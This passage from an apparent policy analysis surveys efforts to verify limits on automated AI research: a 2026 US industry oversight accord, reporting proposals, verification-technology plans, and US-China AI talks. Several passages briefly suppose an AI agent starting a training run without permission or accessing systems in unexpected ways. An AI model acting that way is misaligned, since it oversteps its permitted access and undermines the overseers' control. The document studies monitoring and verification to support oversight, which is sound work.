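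*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also emphasizes how companies work. It argues that it is possible to constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Rules about process suit human approval well, since approval is itself a step in the process. But auditors would have to question staff as well as read the paperwork, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

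### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration in late September 2026. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised strong internal controls to track what their AI can do, teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. President Trump called the accord morally binding.

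The companies met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. According to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December and publish a timetable for technical controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. iDNES.cz adds that the independent committee should also meet by 31 January and will assess whether the companies are complying with the accord.

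These controls could catch an agent that started a training run without permission, because it would have used the company's chips in an unexpected way, but they wouldn't catch an agent whose employer had told it to design its own successor. The statement singles out cybersecurity and biosecurity and doesn't mention AI research. The accord also gives foreign governments no right to see the results.

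A company that hires its own auditor may choose an undemanding one. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by a large group of researchers, describes auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims. An auditor can do this only with access to information the company keeps private. Supporters of the accord can answer that its first auditors should be at work within months, while a treaty would take years, and that their experience would help treaty inspectors.

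*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), comes closer to the subject of the red line. It would require leading developers to send the federal government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and how humans oversee it, and to report any material change within four business days. If model B suddenly took over most of a company's research, officials could hear of it within a week. But they would depend on the company to recognise the change as material and report it accurately. ARI wants the reports to use figures that others can audit, which would help more against deliberate understatement than against a company's failure to notice a change.

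### Building the tools first

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found their case plausible but uncertain. Companies are clearly automating more of their research, but it is less clear that this has made AI improve faster. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. IFP therefore recommends steps that would cost little, or be useful anyway, if the danger never appeared.

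Several of its 23 recommendations concern verification. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy verification technology. The consortium would provide hardware for others to test their methods on, hold prize competitions, and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. Two government research agencies would fund further work, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other side's help.

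Most of this would strengthen checks on training runs, because it concerns chips and data centres. A whole verifiable data centre would be especially useful, since researchers have so far tried many of the methods only on a single chip or in simulation. They could measure how many false alarms 1,000 sensors produce in a month, or how much replay slows a real run. They could also invite a rival government's engineers to try to cheat.

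IFP's version of pacing has a different trigger from the EU's. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and chips to new applications or to safety research. This resembles the red line because it concerns what AI systems do inside the company. However, IFP leaves open which activities to include, so inspectors would not yet have a defined threshold to check.

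The plan's export controls could also make verification harder. IFP wants the United States to tighten controls on chips and chip-making machines and extend its lead, which it says would buy time and leverage. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that a verification system designed in Washington served the same purpose. The controls could also encourage China to make its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build their own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks they are many years behind. But if they catch up, inspectors won't be able to count China's chips by watching American and allied suppliers, and will need access to Chinese factories.

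### Where diplomacy stands

Official US-China talks on AI have so far been about sharing information. The dialogue grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced it as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The two sides held their first session in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

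Later that month both governments published a short text on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, talk again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither version of the text mentions limits or inspections.

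Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command of the technology. If the talks favour checking either training runs or models, they favour models. But each side would describe how it tests its own models, without letting the other test them.

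Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

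None of these arrangements has a published verification provision. The incident channel might carry a warning that an AI system had started an unapproved training run, but only if the government concerned knew about the run and chose to report it. The presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Is a treaty out of reach?

VOA reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. Asia Society expects US-China rivalry to expose any AI safety talks to disputes over intent, access, verification and which side gains.

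Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their draft doesn't exist. They also think a lasting pause would need global enforcement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the pause would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably a couple of years later.

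*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by amodo, replies that verification has to come first because it makes agreement possible between governments that distrust each other, and cites its role in nuclear diplomacy. The argument works well against distrust, but less well against Trump's stated objection that rules would hold back a technology he considers almost entirely good, since better inspection wouldn't make him want the rules.

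Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds that the two countries increasingly agree that AI safety is important. It also notes that the heads of leading AI laboratories on both sides now speak more openly about preparing for human-level AI. This is better evidence of shifting opinion in laboratories than in governments. Xi's and Bessent's remarks on human control are some evidence about governments, though neither committed his country to anything that another country could check.

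A third reply, from Scher and colleagues, is to start with transparency and confidence-building and add limits as support grows. Technical preparation has already begun outside government. In late November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers examined how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They describe approaches that rely on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that these vary in maturity and need more testing. IFP also wants the official dialogue to prepare verification measures, so that they are available if the two governments later decide they need them.

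The weakness of a gradual approach is the time it takes. Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets chips spread and gives governments a reason to build secret data centres. Harack and colleagues thought states would need five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on data-centre computing, so a programme that began now would be ready near the end of 2031. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate their research fully by 2028. A simple forecast by METR is slower, with AI systems doing more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Even on that forecast, verification would be ready only a few months beforehand at most.
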